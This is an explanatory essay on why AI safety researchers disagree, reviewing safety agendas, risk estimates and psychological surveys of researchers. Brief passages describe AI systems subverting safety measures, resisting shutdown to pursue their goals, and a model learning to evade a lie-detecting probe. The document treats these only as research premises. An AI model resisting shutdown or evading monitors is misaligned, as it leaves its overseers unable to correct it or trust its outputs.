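# How Temperament, Training and Career Incentives Shape AI Safety Researchers' Views

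## What a safety agenda is, and what could make one seem plausible

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over them. A safety agenda is a programme of research within that field. People who work on AI disagree about how dangerous the technology is and which agendas are worth pursuing, even when they have read the same papers and used the same models. Some of this disagreement comes from the arguments themselves, but some may come from people's temperament, the discipline they trained in, their employer, and what brings money or standing in their line of work.

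### The main families of agenda

Arb Research, a consultancy, publishes a yearly survey of technical AI safety work. For the 2025 edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the compilers sorted about 800 links into roughly 70 agendas, spending around two hours on each. According to the review's *Methodology*, an agenda can be held together by "similar methods, similar aims, or something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Some agendas are tight, such as the AI company Anthropic's work on "circuits", the small mechanisms inside a model. In others, the people involved barely see themselves as sharing an agenda. "Iterative alignment", the routine correction of a model's outputs through further training, has no leader, though the compilers estimate that more than 500 people work on it full time.

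The map leaves out policy and most work on misuse. Adding governance and research on social harms gives six broad families, which overlap a good deal in practice.

| Family | What its researchers do | Where they tend to locate the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Change the data, feedback or instructions that shape a model | In training that instils the wrong behaviour, which better training could correct |
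| Interpretability | Trace what happens inside a trained model | In goals or knowledge that a model's behaviour does not reveal |
| Evaluations | Test what a model can do and how it tends to behave | In abilities and tendencies that developers fail to notice before release |
| Theory work | Reason mathematically or conceptually about future systems | In properties of very capable systems that experiments on current models would miss |
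| Governance | Study and design laws, standards and agreements | In competition and weak oversight, which reward unsafe releases |
| Research on social harms | Document bias and missing accountability in systems already in use | In the institutions that build and use AI, and the inequalities they carry forward |

One-line summaries of each family hide large differences in assumptions. Inoculation prompting and control research, for example, both fall under work on the behaviour of current models. Developers using inoculation prompting ask a model for mild misbehaviour during training, so that small faults do not lead to general bad conduct. The review's entry on *Inoculation prompting* lists premises including that the relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment (getting a system to aim at what people want), that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice,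 and that alignment is a superficial feature of a model. Control research starts from nearly the opposite position. Its practitioners assume that early powerful systems are misaligned and actively trying to subvert safety measures, then look for protocols that get useful work out of them anyway.

Theorists often begin by arguing that a system has an incentive to resist shutdown whatever its goal, because it will usually achieve less of that goal once someone switches it off. The review's *Orthodox Problems* entry lists this among the core difficulties on one view of the field. If the argument holds, good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence that much more capable ones will behave well.

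In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a founding statement of its approach, Anthropic took the experimenters' side. It argued that the space of possible systems and failures is too large to cross "from the armchair alone", and that some dangers may appear only in models close to human level, so safety researchers need access to the most advanced models. Anthropic (2026) later applied the same logic to research on security, the economy and society. The argument may be right, but it also suits a company whose business is building such models. The 2023 statement also includes the usual premise of governance work, that rapid progress may set off races in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems.

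*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces research on social harms to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology, whereas safety research in the narrower sense grew out of philosophical work on existential risk. Safety researchers tend to attribute problems to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers ask whose objective it was. Critics of safety research say that focusing on speculative catastrophes diverts money and attention from harms happening now, mostly to people with little power. Critics of ethics research reply that a demand for "justice" gives engineers nothing definite to build.

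Even the way safety agendas are sorted depends on who sorts them. A postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, an AI safety research centre, offered a different scheme in *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) and warned that it probably favoured the areas they knew best.

### Three judgements that people run together

A researcher's answer to "How worried are you about AI?", and the job that goes with that answer, depend on at least three separate questions.

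The first is how large the risk is. Researchers often express this as a risk estimate, the probability they give to a stated catastrophe by a stated date. An estimate for the worst outcomes is informally called "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a news report, shows how widely these estimates vary. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Some of the gap arises because speakers mean different things, such as literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Many public estimates also give no date.

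The second judgement is which agenda would reduce the risk. Two people can agree that a disaster is likely and disagree entirely about what would prevent it. The third is which agenda to work on oneself. The careers charity 80,000 Hours separates these questions in *Want to do good?*, its general advice on choosing a problem. It first asks how large, neglected and solvable a problem is, and only then about personal fit, which it considers important enough that a person may do better in an area they think less pressing. In its guide to the field, *AI safety technical research*, it recommends experimental work for strong software engineers and theory for strong mathematicians. An engineer and a mathematician who follow that advice will work on different agendas even if they agree about the risk and how to reduce it.

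Geoffrey Hinton and Evan Hubinger show how far the judgements can diverge. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%, and Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts it above 10% within a decade, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). These estimates match only roughly, because in remarks that Fortune reported, Hinton attached the same range to AI "taking over", which need not mean extinction, and called it a "wild guess". Still, their estimates are far closer to each other than to Yampolskiy's or LeCun's.

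Their remedies differ. Hinton wants companies to give AI systems something like "maternal instincts", so that the systems would still care about people even when they are more powerful than us (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*). Hubinger's team works on alignment science, which Anthropic defines as finding out whether systems really are aligned and how well the available techniques work, through methods such as interpretability and adversarial testing. Hubinger made the estimate while backing Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest at the danger. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the risk but stayed at the company to lead research.

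The first two judgements do influence each other, mainly through a person's view of how hard the problem is. Anthropic's 2023 statement describes three cases. If safety is easy, existing methods such as training on human ratings of a model's answers are nearly enough, and research should turn to misuse and economic disruption. If it is moderately hard, further rounds of the same methods may work, or interpretability may become the most promising approach. If it is practically impossible, researchers should try to prove that and help stop development. Richard Ngo observes in *Defining alignment research* that the harder a researcher thinks alignment is, the more of the existing research looks useless or even harmful to them. Ngo's example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders. Paul Christiano, who used to run alignment research at OpenAI, has defended work on training from human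 feedback that a strict pessimist would reject.

Disagreement of this kind can be total, even between people who have evidently read the same work. In the discussion beneath Ngo's essay, one participant says that Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, has done more than almost anyone else to benefit alignment, while another calls Olah's work "approximately irrelevant to alignment".

### Candidate explanations

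*Why do scientists disagree?*, a study of how people account for scientific disputes, separates causes that lie with the experts from those that lie with the world. Experts may be incompetent, reach the limits of human judgement, or let their attitudes and interests bias their claims, deliberately or not. They may also have learned different methods in their fields. The world itself may be uncertain in ways that expertise cannot remove. A dispute can have several of these causes at once.

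For AI safety, six candidates deserve separate treatment.

- Evidence and argument. Researchers may hold different information or find different arguments convincing. If this were the whole story, two of them who compared reasons should be able to find a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view, and should move once they learned the answer.
- Temperament, meaning stable differences in personality, thinking style and moral emphasis. Here colleagues with the same job and the same reading would still differ, in ways that a questionnaire could partly predict.
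- Disciplinary training. Someone who learned to trust controlled experiments may give little weight to a chain of reasoning about systems that do not exist yet, while a philosopher or mathematician may find such a chain perfectly ordinary evidence.
- Employer. Colleagues, unreleased models and the prevailing opinion of a workplace could all change a person's mind, though a company may also simply attract and hire people who already agree with it.
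- Money: pay, equity or funding whose value depends on what a researcher concludes.
- Career rewards, which include publications, job offers and the respect of peers. These favour work that produces recognisable results on a short schedule.

The people involved are aware of this. When Anthropic defended its expectation of rapid AI progress, it added that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". The *Shallow review* acknowledges that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things a researcher can already write a paper about.

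The candidate influences may not affect all three judgements equally. Career rewards, for example, could determine what a person works on without changing their risk estimate. A survey of what people work on therefore measures the third judgement, not their views on what would make AI safe.

People are also tempted to explain expert disagreement by its unflattering causes. *Why do experts disagree?*, a paper on conflicting health advice, builds a taxonomy of causes from the literature and interviews with experts. It notes that many consumers attribute the conflicts to the experts' credibility, though some point to the uncertainty and complexity of the research. An outsider could easily attribute disagreements among AI researchers to their credibility too.

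### How to read the statistics

Most of the evidence on these explanations consists of associations between questionnaire answers. The basic measure of association is the correlation coefficient, r. To compute it, a researcher finds how many standard deviations each person's two scores are above or below the group average (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread), multiplies the two numbers, and averages the products over the group. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation.

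The square of a correlation r is the share of the variance in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. For r = 0.18, that is about 3%. Other factors and measurement error account for the remaining 97%. If a personality trait and enthusiasm for some agenda were correlated at r = 0.18, and both followed a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 people in the upper half on the trait would also be in the upper half on enthusiasm, compared with 50 if there were no relation. That is a real tendency across a population, but it is close to useless for guessing what a particular researcher thinks.

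Even this correlation is uncertain in a small sample. With 125 respondents, the 95% confidence interval around r = 0.18 (roughly the range of true values that fit the data) runs from just above zero to about 0.34. With 1,000 respondents, it narrows to between 0.12 and 0.24.

A standardised coefficient, often written β, comes from a regression, which predicts one outcome from several things at once. It is the predicted change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. If β is 0.2 for a trait, someone who scores higher on that trait than about 84% of people, and is average on the other predictors, is predicted to be 0.2 standard deviations above average on the outcome, at about the 58th percentile. β equals the correlation r when there is only one predictor. With several, it generally differs from r, and its square is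 no longer a share of variance. Researchers can hold fixed only what they measured, so if they never asked about employer, the coefficient for personality may partly reflect differences between employers.

The response rate is the share of invited people who answered. If researchers invite 1,000 people, 150 reply, and 90 of those (60%) say they fear a catastrophe, the true figure for the whole group could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the other 850 share the fear, to 94%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is likely, but the replies alone don't show where in that range the true figure lies. A low response rate matters little when people's decision to answer is unrelated to their views. That is doubtful for AI risk, because people who care about the subject are more likely to open the survey. A questionnaire that anyone can find on a forum has no response rate, since nobody knows how many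 people saw it and didn't answer.

Finally, it matters how many associations a study tested. By the usual convention, a result is "statistically significant" if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. A survey that compares 10 traits with 12 opinions makes 120 tests. Even if no trait were related to any opinion, about 6 tests would come out significant, and a write-up that reported only those 6 would make them look like discoveries. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 125 respondents, a correlation of r = 0.18 is just significant as a single test, but after correction for 120 tests, r would have to reach about 0.31. The correction is strict and will reject some real effects along with the false ones. A better check is to name the association in advance and look for it again in a new group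 of people.

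## Temperament: personality, thinking style and moral values

Psychologists measure temperament by asking people how much they agree with statements about themselves, such as that they plan their lives logically or like to act on a whim.

Temperament differs from mood, which changes within days or weeks, and from disciplinary training, which people pick up from teachers and colleagues. It also differs from ideology, which is a set of positions on how society should work and concerns what a person believes more than how they tend to think. These categories overlap in practice. Someone who answers a questionnaire during a bad month will probably come out more anxious than usual, and some scales of moral values contain statements close to political opinions.

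### Psychologists and the questions that divide them

The strongest evidence that temperament is associated with scientific opinion comes from psychology, where rival schools have argued for decades over how to explain the mind. Sulik, Rim and colleagues (2025), in *Differences in psychologists’ cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides*, surveyed 7,973 researchers in psychology and neighbouring fields. They emailed 278,692 addresses taken from journal articles, and only about 3% of the invitations led to a response. Respondents had published more psychology papers than non-respondents (a median of 6 against 3) and were more likely to work in the United States (48% against 40%).

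Each respondent moved a slider between two opposing statements on 16 disputed themes. These included whether biological mechanisms are the key to understanding behaviour, and whether the things psychologists study, such as short-term memory, really exist or are just theoretical constructs. Every theme had supporters at both extremes, though opinion on some was lopsided. For instance, most respondents rejected the idea that people are rationally self-interested, which scored an average of 28 out of 100.

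Respondents then answered questions on 14 traits. Some concerned how people think in words or pictures, such as whether they can easily rotate a shape in their mind. Others included enjoyment of difficult thinking, fondness for planning, breadth of interest and the wish to lead. Tolerance of ambiguity was associated with the widest range of opinions. It is how comfortable a person is with questions that lack clear-cut answers. People who lose interest in a problem once they suspect it has no solution score low on this trait.

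| Disputed claim | Correlation with tolerance of ambiguity |
|---|---|
| People act out of rational self-interest | −0.18 |
| Constructs such as working memory really exist | −0.15 |
| Computers are a useful analogy for the mind | −0.13 |
| Mathematical models matter for progress in psychology | −0.12 |
| Biological mechanisms are the key to behaviour | −0.10 |
| Without language, human thought would be unrecognisable | 0.00 |
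| Explanations of thinking should be sensitive to context | 0.08 |
| Good explanations consider several mental processes together | 0.12 |

The team tested the correlations between 16 themes and 14 traits, 224 in all, and applied the Bonferroni correction to all of them. Twelve of the 16 correlations for tolerance of ambiguity remained significant. Across all the traits, the significant correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.18 in absolute value.

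Answers on rational self-interest had a standard deviation of about 24 points on the slider. A correlation of −0.18 means that a researcher one standard deviation above average in tolerance of ambiguity would be predicted to answer about 4 points lower than the average researcher. Two researchers, one a standard deviation above average in that trait and the other a standard deviation below, would be predicted to answer about 9 points apart, which is a small gap given how widely answers varied.

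A researcher's field predicted their views much better than their tolerance of ambiguity did. In a regression on the claim about biological mechanisms, cognitive neuroscientists scored 0.59 standard deviations higher than other researchers, with the other predictors held fixed. Researchers whose tolerance of ambiguity was one standard deviation higher scored only 0.11 lower.

In a few of the results, people seem to be generalising from their own minds. Researchers who described themselves as verbal thinkers were slightly more likely to believe that human thought depends on language (β = 0.05), even after the team controlled for whether they studied language or culture.

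### Comparing researchers two at a time

These correlations may exist only because temperament influences which work people choose, and that work then shapes their views. For example, people who tolerate ambiguity might choose to do interviews, and years of interviewing might then convince them that context matters. Sulik and colleagues used a four-step analysis to test whether people with similar traits hold similar views even after accounting for how similar their research is.

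1. They turned each person's answers into lists of numbers, with one list for the 16 themes, one for the traits, and one each for research areas, methods and topics.
2. For every pair of people, they calculated how similar the two lists of each kind were. Their measure was cosine similarity, which for lists a and b is Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²). It equals 1 when the two lists have the same pattern and 0 when the patterns are unrelated. With 6,932 people, this gave about 24 million pairs.
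3. They checked whether pairs with similar traits also had similar views. The correlation was 0.10. For scale, the correlation between similarity of research area and similarity of topic was 0.13, and between area and methods it was 0.22.
4. They ran a regression that predicted similarity of views from similarity of traits, methods, areas and topics all at once. Since each person appears in thousands of pairs, the regression also included a term for each person.

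Similarity of traits still predicted similarity of views after controlling for similarity of methods, research area and topics. If two pairs of researchers are equally alike in those three respects, but one pair is one standard deviation more alike in traits, the model predicts that that pair's views will be about 0.02 standard deviations more alike. This effect is tiny, but its coefficient (0.022) is nearly as large as the one for working in similar areas of psychology (0.026). The coefficients for methods and topics were 0.046 and 0.008.

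The figure could underestimate or overestimate the effect of temperament. It could be too low because the lists contain every trait and every theme, including many combinations that are unrelated. Holding methods fixed also removes any effect temperament has on which methods people choose, and the team points out that graduate students usually choose their lab. The figure could be too high because the categories were broad. Two social psychologists who both use surveys may have trained under supervisors from rival schools, and the analysis would treat their backgrounds as the same. Some of what looks like temperament could therefore be training that the questionnaire missed, and a sample of 24 million pairs does not correct for this.

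The team also tested whether temperament shows up in what people publish. With respondents' consent, they linked the answers to publication records and built three computer models, which placed each researcher according to the wording of their titles and abstracts, the literature they cited, and their co-authors. About 4,800 people had enough data to compare wording and citations. After controls, people with similar traits wrote slightly more similar abstracts (coefficient 0.007) and cited slightly more similar work (0.003). The corresponding coefficients for research area were much larger, at 0.097 and 0.299. Temperament is therefore detectable in the literature, but the effect is so small that hardly anyone would notice it by reading the papers.

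### What correlations this small can explain

Sulik and colleagues accept that most of the effects they found are small, and argue that this is to be expected. An earlier study found correlations of 0.28 to 0.38 between personality and broad theoretical outlook, but its participants ranged from physicists to anthropologists. Psychologists differ less from one another than researchers across such varied fields, so the team treats those correlations as an upper limit. They add that if easily observed traits strongly constrained what scientists think, everyone would have noticed by now.

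Imprecise questionnaires make the relation look weaker than it is. In the study that validated the tolerance scale, the same people's scores six months apart correlated at 0.63. Dividing the correlation of 0.18 by the square root of 0.63 gives about 0.23, a rough estimate of what the correlation would be with a perfectly steady measure of the trait. That corresponds to about 5% of the variance in opinion instead of 3%. Several traits together would account for more than any one of them, but most of the disagreement would still need another explanation.

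By the same arithmetic, such an effect would change risk estimates only a little. Suppose a trait correlated at 0.18 with the logarithm of people's estimates, and one standard deviation of those estimates was a factor of ten. Someone one standard deviation above average on the trait would have a predicted estimate about 1.5 times the typical one. The predicted estimates of someone two standard deviations above average and someone two below would differ by a factor of about 5. Public estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe differ by far more.

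Small correlations matter more for groups than for individuals, especially at the extremes. If a trait and an opinion both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.18, about 10 of every 100 people in the top 5% on the trait will also be in the top 5% on the opinion, compared with 5 if the two were unrelated. A research agenda that appeals only to people with unusual views could therefore attract noticeably more people with unusual personalities.

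It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI safety. The psychology team expects similar patterns in other fields but tested only one. The effects might be stronger in AI safety because it has less evidence to settle its disputes and draws people from disciplines as different as mathematics and sociology. But people who choose to work on AI safety may resemble each other in the relevant traits, which would make any correlation harder to detect.

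### Philosophers and the mental imagery debate

Philosophy is perhaps closer to theoretical AI safety, since both deal with questions that experiments cannot easily settle. The psychologist and philosopher William James called the history of philosophy largely "a certain clash of human temperaments". In 1907 he wrote that a philosopher's temperament "gives him a stronger bias than any of his more strictly objective premises", even though philosophers offer only impersonal reasons for their views. James divided philosophers into the tender-minded, who tend to be religious and optimistic and to believe in free will, and the tough-minded, who prefer facts to principles and lean towards materialism.

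Yaden and Anderson tested this in *The psychology of philosophy* (2021). They emailed a survey to 3,683 people, most of them at leading philosophy departments, and also shared the link online. The final sample of 314 professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students gave their views on 30 standard philosophical questions and completed a set of psychological scales. These included a short measure of the Big Five, the most widely used model of personality. The five traits are openness (interest in new ideas and experiences), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (sensitivity to negative emotion).

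The results gave James's idea little support. The researchers had predicted that agreeable and conscientious philosophers would lean towards a cluster of views that included belief in God and a non-physical mind. The correlations with that cluster were 0.07 and 0.06, neither significant. When they compared each Big Five trait with all 70 possible answers to the questions and corrected for the number of tests, no correlation was significant.

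Some other characteristics did correlate with philosophical views. Philosophers who were more interested in numerical information were more likely to be consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes (r = 0.22), and less likely to favour virtue ethics (r = −0.25). Skill with numbers was unrelated to any view. Philosophers who reported a profound religious experience were much more likely to believe in God (r = 0.63), but Yaden and Anderson acknowledge that the two questions partly measure the same thing. Philosophers who denied free will reported lower satisfaction with life (r = −0.24).

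The null result for personality is weaker than it looks. With 314 people and a correction for 70 tests, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to count as significant. The largest correlation between a trait and a single theme among the psychologists was 0.18, so an effect of that size would not have reached significance here. The study does make James's stronger claim hard to believe, at least for the Big Five. Even Yaden and Anderson, in *The prejudices of philosophers*, a popular essay about the study, say they don't doubt that philosophers reach their views mostly by weighing up arguments.

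Later work on thinking style supports the same conclusion. *Great minds do not think alike*, a paper on philosophers' tendency to reflect before answering, reports that only some links between reflection and philosophical views remained after controlling for education and other factors. Less reflective respondents were still more likely to believe in God, and more reflective ones were still more likely to think that science reveals the fundamental nature of the world.

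The mental imagery debate is about whether the images people seem to see in their heads are really picture-like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, most laypeople and experts probably accept some version of the picture theory, but many philosophers and psychologists have argued strongly against it. Sulik and colleagues cite two earlier studies that linked cognitive scientists' positions in this debate to how vivid their own imagery was. That link alone doesn't show that each side was simply describing its own mind.

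Thomas (1989), in *Experience and Theory as Determinants of Attitudes toward Mental Representation*, warns against that conclusion. People can be for or against mental images in several senses, and if they confuse these, they can mistake a difference in theory for a difference in experience, even in themselves. His example is John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, who first reported vivid imagery and later denied that mental images existed. Watson's theory and his description of himself had changed, but his imagination presumably had not changed that much.

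The same could happen with any trait that people report about themselves. Someone who becomes convinced that AI may kill everyone could start to rate themselves as more nervous or easily upset. A survey taken afterwards would record an anxious person with a high risk estimate, and readers could easily conclude, wrongly, that the anxiety led to the estimate.

### The survey of alignment researchers

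Only one published study seems to have measured the temperament of alignment researchers and compared it directly with their views on research. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, ran the survey in early 2024, and *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the results. About 125 people took part. Most were under 30, about 40% had been in the field for two years or more, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

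The questionnaire covered the Big Five, self-control, risk-taking, optimism, communal orientation and three moral values (traditionalism, compassion and liberty). To measure how steeply they discount the future, respondents chose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. Researchers usually summarise these choices with a number k in the formula V = A / (1 + kD), where V is what a sum A is worth today to someone who must wait D days for it, and a higher k means less patience. At k = 0.01, $100 in 30 days is worth about $77 today. Respondents also rated their agreement with statements about the field and how promising they found different kinds of research.

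Compared with a published sample of the general population, the alignment researchers scored significantly higher on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest gap for neuroticism. They put little weight on tradition and a lot on compassion, and their scores on liberty were spread fairly evenly around the middle. More than 70% discounted the future very little, and fewer than 15% were strong risk-takers. Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion and aversion to risk may help attract people to AI safety, and may also discourage them from bold research.

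They then tried to predict people's positions from their traits using a random forest. This method builds many decision trees from random portions of the data and combines their predictions by majority vote. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this person's liberty score above 3?" The predictions were significantly better than chance. How much a person valued liberty was the most useful trait for predicting their response to the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development", which more than 60% agreed with. Self-control was the most useful trait for predicting how promising people found research on controlling AI systems.

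People who discounted the future more steeply were more supportive of theory work (r = 0.19, p = 0.03), which was the least popular kind of research in the survey overall. The leaders of alignment organisations included a group who scored extremely high on general optimism, based on questions that did not mention AI, such as whether they have a "glass-half-full" mentality.

Each finding is weaker than it first appears. Predictions that are better than chance can still be poor. On a question with two equally common answers, a classifier that was right for 59% of 125 people would beat chance by the usual statistical standard but still be wrong for about two in five. Ranking first for usefulness is not much evidence on its own, because some trait has to come first. The ranking also doesn't show whether people who value liberty supported a pause more or less than others.

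The liberty result is also hard to interpret because the scale partly measures resistance to government control, and a pause in AI development would most likely need governments to enforce it. If the scale and the question about a pause both measure the same attitude to regulation, the result shows that one political opinion helps to predict another, which is little evidence about temperament in the ordinary sense.

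People who discount the future more tend to like theory work more, which is surprising because theory usually takes longer than experiments to produce useful results. Berg and colleagues propose that these people feel less urgency about alignment, and so are happier with research that has no immediate use. That may be true, but they could have explained the opposite result at least as easily. The correlation has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.35, and it would not have been significant if they had corrected for even two tests.

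The team could have made many more than two comparisons. The Big Five, the three moral values and the five other scales make 13 traits, and comparing those with only ten statements would already take 130 tests. The team rightly describes the project as exploratory and asks others to repeat it with a narrower focus.

The figure for leaders, 18% of 125, is only about 22 people. Optimists may be more likely to found organisations, or founders may learn to describe themselves as optimists because funders and recruits expect it. The survey doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

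### Who answered the survey

AE Studio recruited almost everyone through a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment discussion takes place. The survey therefore has no response rate, and researchers who don't read the forum had little chance of taking part. The company promised $40 to an AI safety charity for each eligible respondent. It donated $3,720, enough for 93 people, so about a quarter of the sample either was ineligible or never chose a charity.

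When the results came out, one reader, who had started the questionnaire and given up, suspected that respondents were mostly junior people without full-time positions, and that the organisations they led were small or informal. The team replied that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. The team could also point to respondents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and some twenty other organisations, though a single respondent was enough to put an organisation on that list. The reply makes it unlikely that the sample consisted of hobbyists, but does not show that it resembled the field. Berg and colleagues also say that stricter inclusion rules did not change their main results, but that check cannot account for people who never answered.

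Self-selection can distort correlations as well as averages. Suppose some people complete a long questionnaire because they are conscientious, and others because they strongly support a pause. The less conscientious respondents will then tend to be strong supporters of a pause, so conscientiousness and support for a pause would look related even if they were unrelated in the field as a whole.

A larger survey gives a reason to doubt the personality profile in particular. In 2018, about 1,500 people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that overlaps with AI safety, answered a short Big Five questionnaire. The analysts compared them with people of the same age and gender, because personality scores vary with both. Men aged 21 to 30 were less neurotic than the general public, by about 0.39 standard deviations, and slightly more conscientious,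 by about 0.18.

AE Studio surveyed about 250 people from the same movement alongside its alignment survey and found that they were instead more neurotic than the general population. The two surveys of the movement took place six years apart, used different scales and reached different people, so a real change is possible. But AE Studio compared simple averages with a published sample that appears to have come only from Brazil, and it used the same comparison for alignment researchers. The claim that alignment researchers are unusually neurotic therefore rests on a method whose result for a neighbouring group contradicted the other survey.

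The 2018 survey also found only small associations between personality and what people did and cared about. People less inclined to imagine themselves in someone else's position gave slightly higher priority to long-term causes, including risks from AI, than to causes such as global poverty. This link remained after controlling for age and sex and correcting for multiple tests. People more open to experience tended to donate a little less. If personality strongly determined which problems people choose to work on, a sample this large should have shown it clearly.

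No replication of the AE Studio survey seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The company released its anonymised data and code, so anyone can count the statistical tests or recalculate how well traits predict positions. But reanalysing the same 125 people cannot show whether the patterns hold for anyone else. If the true correlation between discounting the future and support for theory work is 0.19, a new survey would need about 215 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

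## Disciplinary training: which methods count as evidence

Psychologists who used similar methods tended to hold similar views, more so than psychologists who had similar traits. AI safety draws on fields whose methods differ far more than psychologists' methods do, and training in one of these fields could affect a researcher's views in several ways.

The simplest way training influences researchers is through skills, which mainly affect which agenda they work on. Someone who can already train neural networks can start an interpretability experiment this week, while someone who has never run an interview study has to learn how, get ethical approval and find participants.

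Researchers also learn a standard of proof from their training. Just as experimenters distrust untested arguments, mathematicians learn to distrust a pattern that has held in every case so far, because the next case may break it. These habits could change a researcher's risk estimate and which agendas they find promising.

Finally, training determines whom a person meets. MATS, a fellowship that places new AI safety researchers with mentors, reported in its *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 52% of the fellows' presentations featured interpretability. Fellows also said that finding mentors and collaborators was among the obstacles that shrank most during the programme. One reader pointed out that a cohort's interests depend on both the programme and how it selects people. The mentors may have won fellows over to interpretability, or they may have chosen fellows who already liked it.

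### Engineers and philosophers on AI risk

In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt divided thinking about AI risk into an engineering approach and a philosophical one. Engineers start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or that are minor but likely to grow. Philosophers start from the most advanced systems they can imagine and are willing to use thought experiments such as Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. The two approaches share some concerns but treat them differently.

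| Issue | Engineering approach | Philosophical approach |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with the wrong objectives | Existing products, such as Facebook's recommender system, already show the problem | Conceptual arguments suggest it could threaten humanity's existence |
| Situations unlike the training data | Failures such as those of self-driving cars need fixing | More data will fix those; the danger is in situations where people cannot supply data even in principle |
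| Choice of tasks to study | Important tasks that current systems do badly | Tasks with an abstract property that seems important, such as deception learned by imitation |

In Steinhardt's experience, committed engineers tend to consider the philosophical approach confused and ungrounded, while committed philosophers consider most engineering work misguided and, at best, irrelevant to long-term safety. Both complaints are about evidence, because engineers think observations don't constrain the philosophers' arguments, and philosophers think engineers are carefully measuring problems that will probably disappear.

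Steinhardt began mostly on the engineering side and came to think that machine learning researchers badly underrate philosophy. Steinhardt argues for this as an engineer would, from the field's record of changing in kind as it has grown in scale. The follow-up essay *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* gives the example of learning itself, which researchers had discussed since the 1950s but which became a dominant approach only in the 1980s and 1990s. Anyone who extrapolates from this record should expect future systems to fail in ways no present system does, and thought experiments are one of the few ways to think about such failures in advance. But Steinhardt also thinks philosophers underrate data, because findings about current systems often generalise surprisingly far, and concludes that neither approach is satisfactory.

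One reader objected that all the evidence for sudden changes came from the engineering side, and that there was no evidence that philosophers were better at predicting them. Steinhardt replied that both approaches have strengths, and suggested moving machine learning's usual mix of about 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy closer to half and half. The objection still has force, because past surprises are a good reason to expect more of them but don't help anyone decide which thought experiment to believe.

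Steinhardt was describing impressions of colleagues and did not count how many people held each view or record what they had studied. The essay does contain one informative case, that of Steinhardt, whose own standards changed despite a decade in machine learning.

### How three people might judge one proposal

Suppose a company wants to stop its chatbot from lying. It proposes adding a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether the model believes what it is writing. In tests, the probe detects all 300 lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers.

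A machine learning engineer would probably find this encouraging. If a probe misses none of 300 lies, its true miss rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The engineer would want to see the result hold on other models and on lies designed to fool the probe. The engineer would also worry about false alarms. If 100 of every 100,000 answers are lies, the probe will flag those 100 along with about 999 honest answers, so only one alarm in eleven will be real. An engineer would treat this as a defect to reduce, perhaps by adding a second check.

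A mathematician would notice that the 1% limit applies only if future lies resemble the ones in the test. A more capable model might lie differently, especially if training had rewarded it for getting past the probe, and thousands more of the same tests would not show whether it did. The mathematician would ask for a precise definition of lying and a proof that, under stated assumptions, every lie leaves a trace the probe can detect. The engineer might answer that nobody can prove this about a real network, and that any assumptions simple enough for a proof would be false.

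A sociologist might want evidence that a higher score on the original test would not provide. They might start by asking who decided which test answers were lies, and whether other people would have agreed. They would want to watch the staff who receive the alarms, since people who find ten false alarms for every real lie may stop checking. They might also ask whose questions set off most of the false alarms, because those users would get worse service.

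These objections are compatible, because the probe could pass every test the engineer thinks of and still fail for the mathematician's reason or the sociologist's.

### A survey of researchers in four areas

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences among people who work on AI safety and ethics. It surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them. Of the 93, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 sociotechnical work (in fields such as psychology and social science), 25 governance and 10 normative work (philosophy or ethics). These categories describe current work, so they are only a rough guide to what people studied.

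The survey described four risks: programmers losing their skills, minority languages dying out, biased decisions in courts and hospitals, and human extinction. Respondents rated how serious each risk was, counting both likelihood and severity, and how likely it was to have happened already. They then rated how useful four methods would be for dealing with each risk. Some of the methods involved collecting evidence from people, which the team calls human research. For extinction, the four methods were interpretability, automated tests for misaligned values, work with expert red-teamers (people who try to make a system misbehave) and interviews with teams whose systems had behaved worryingly.

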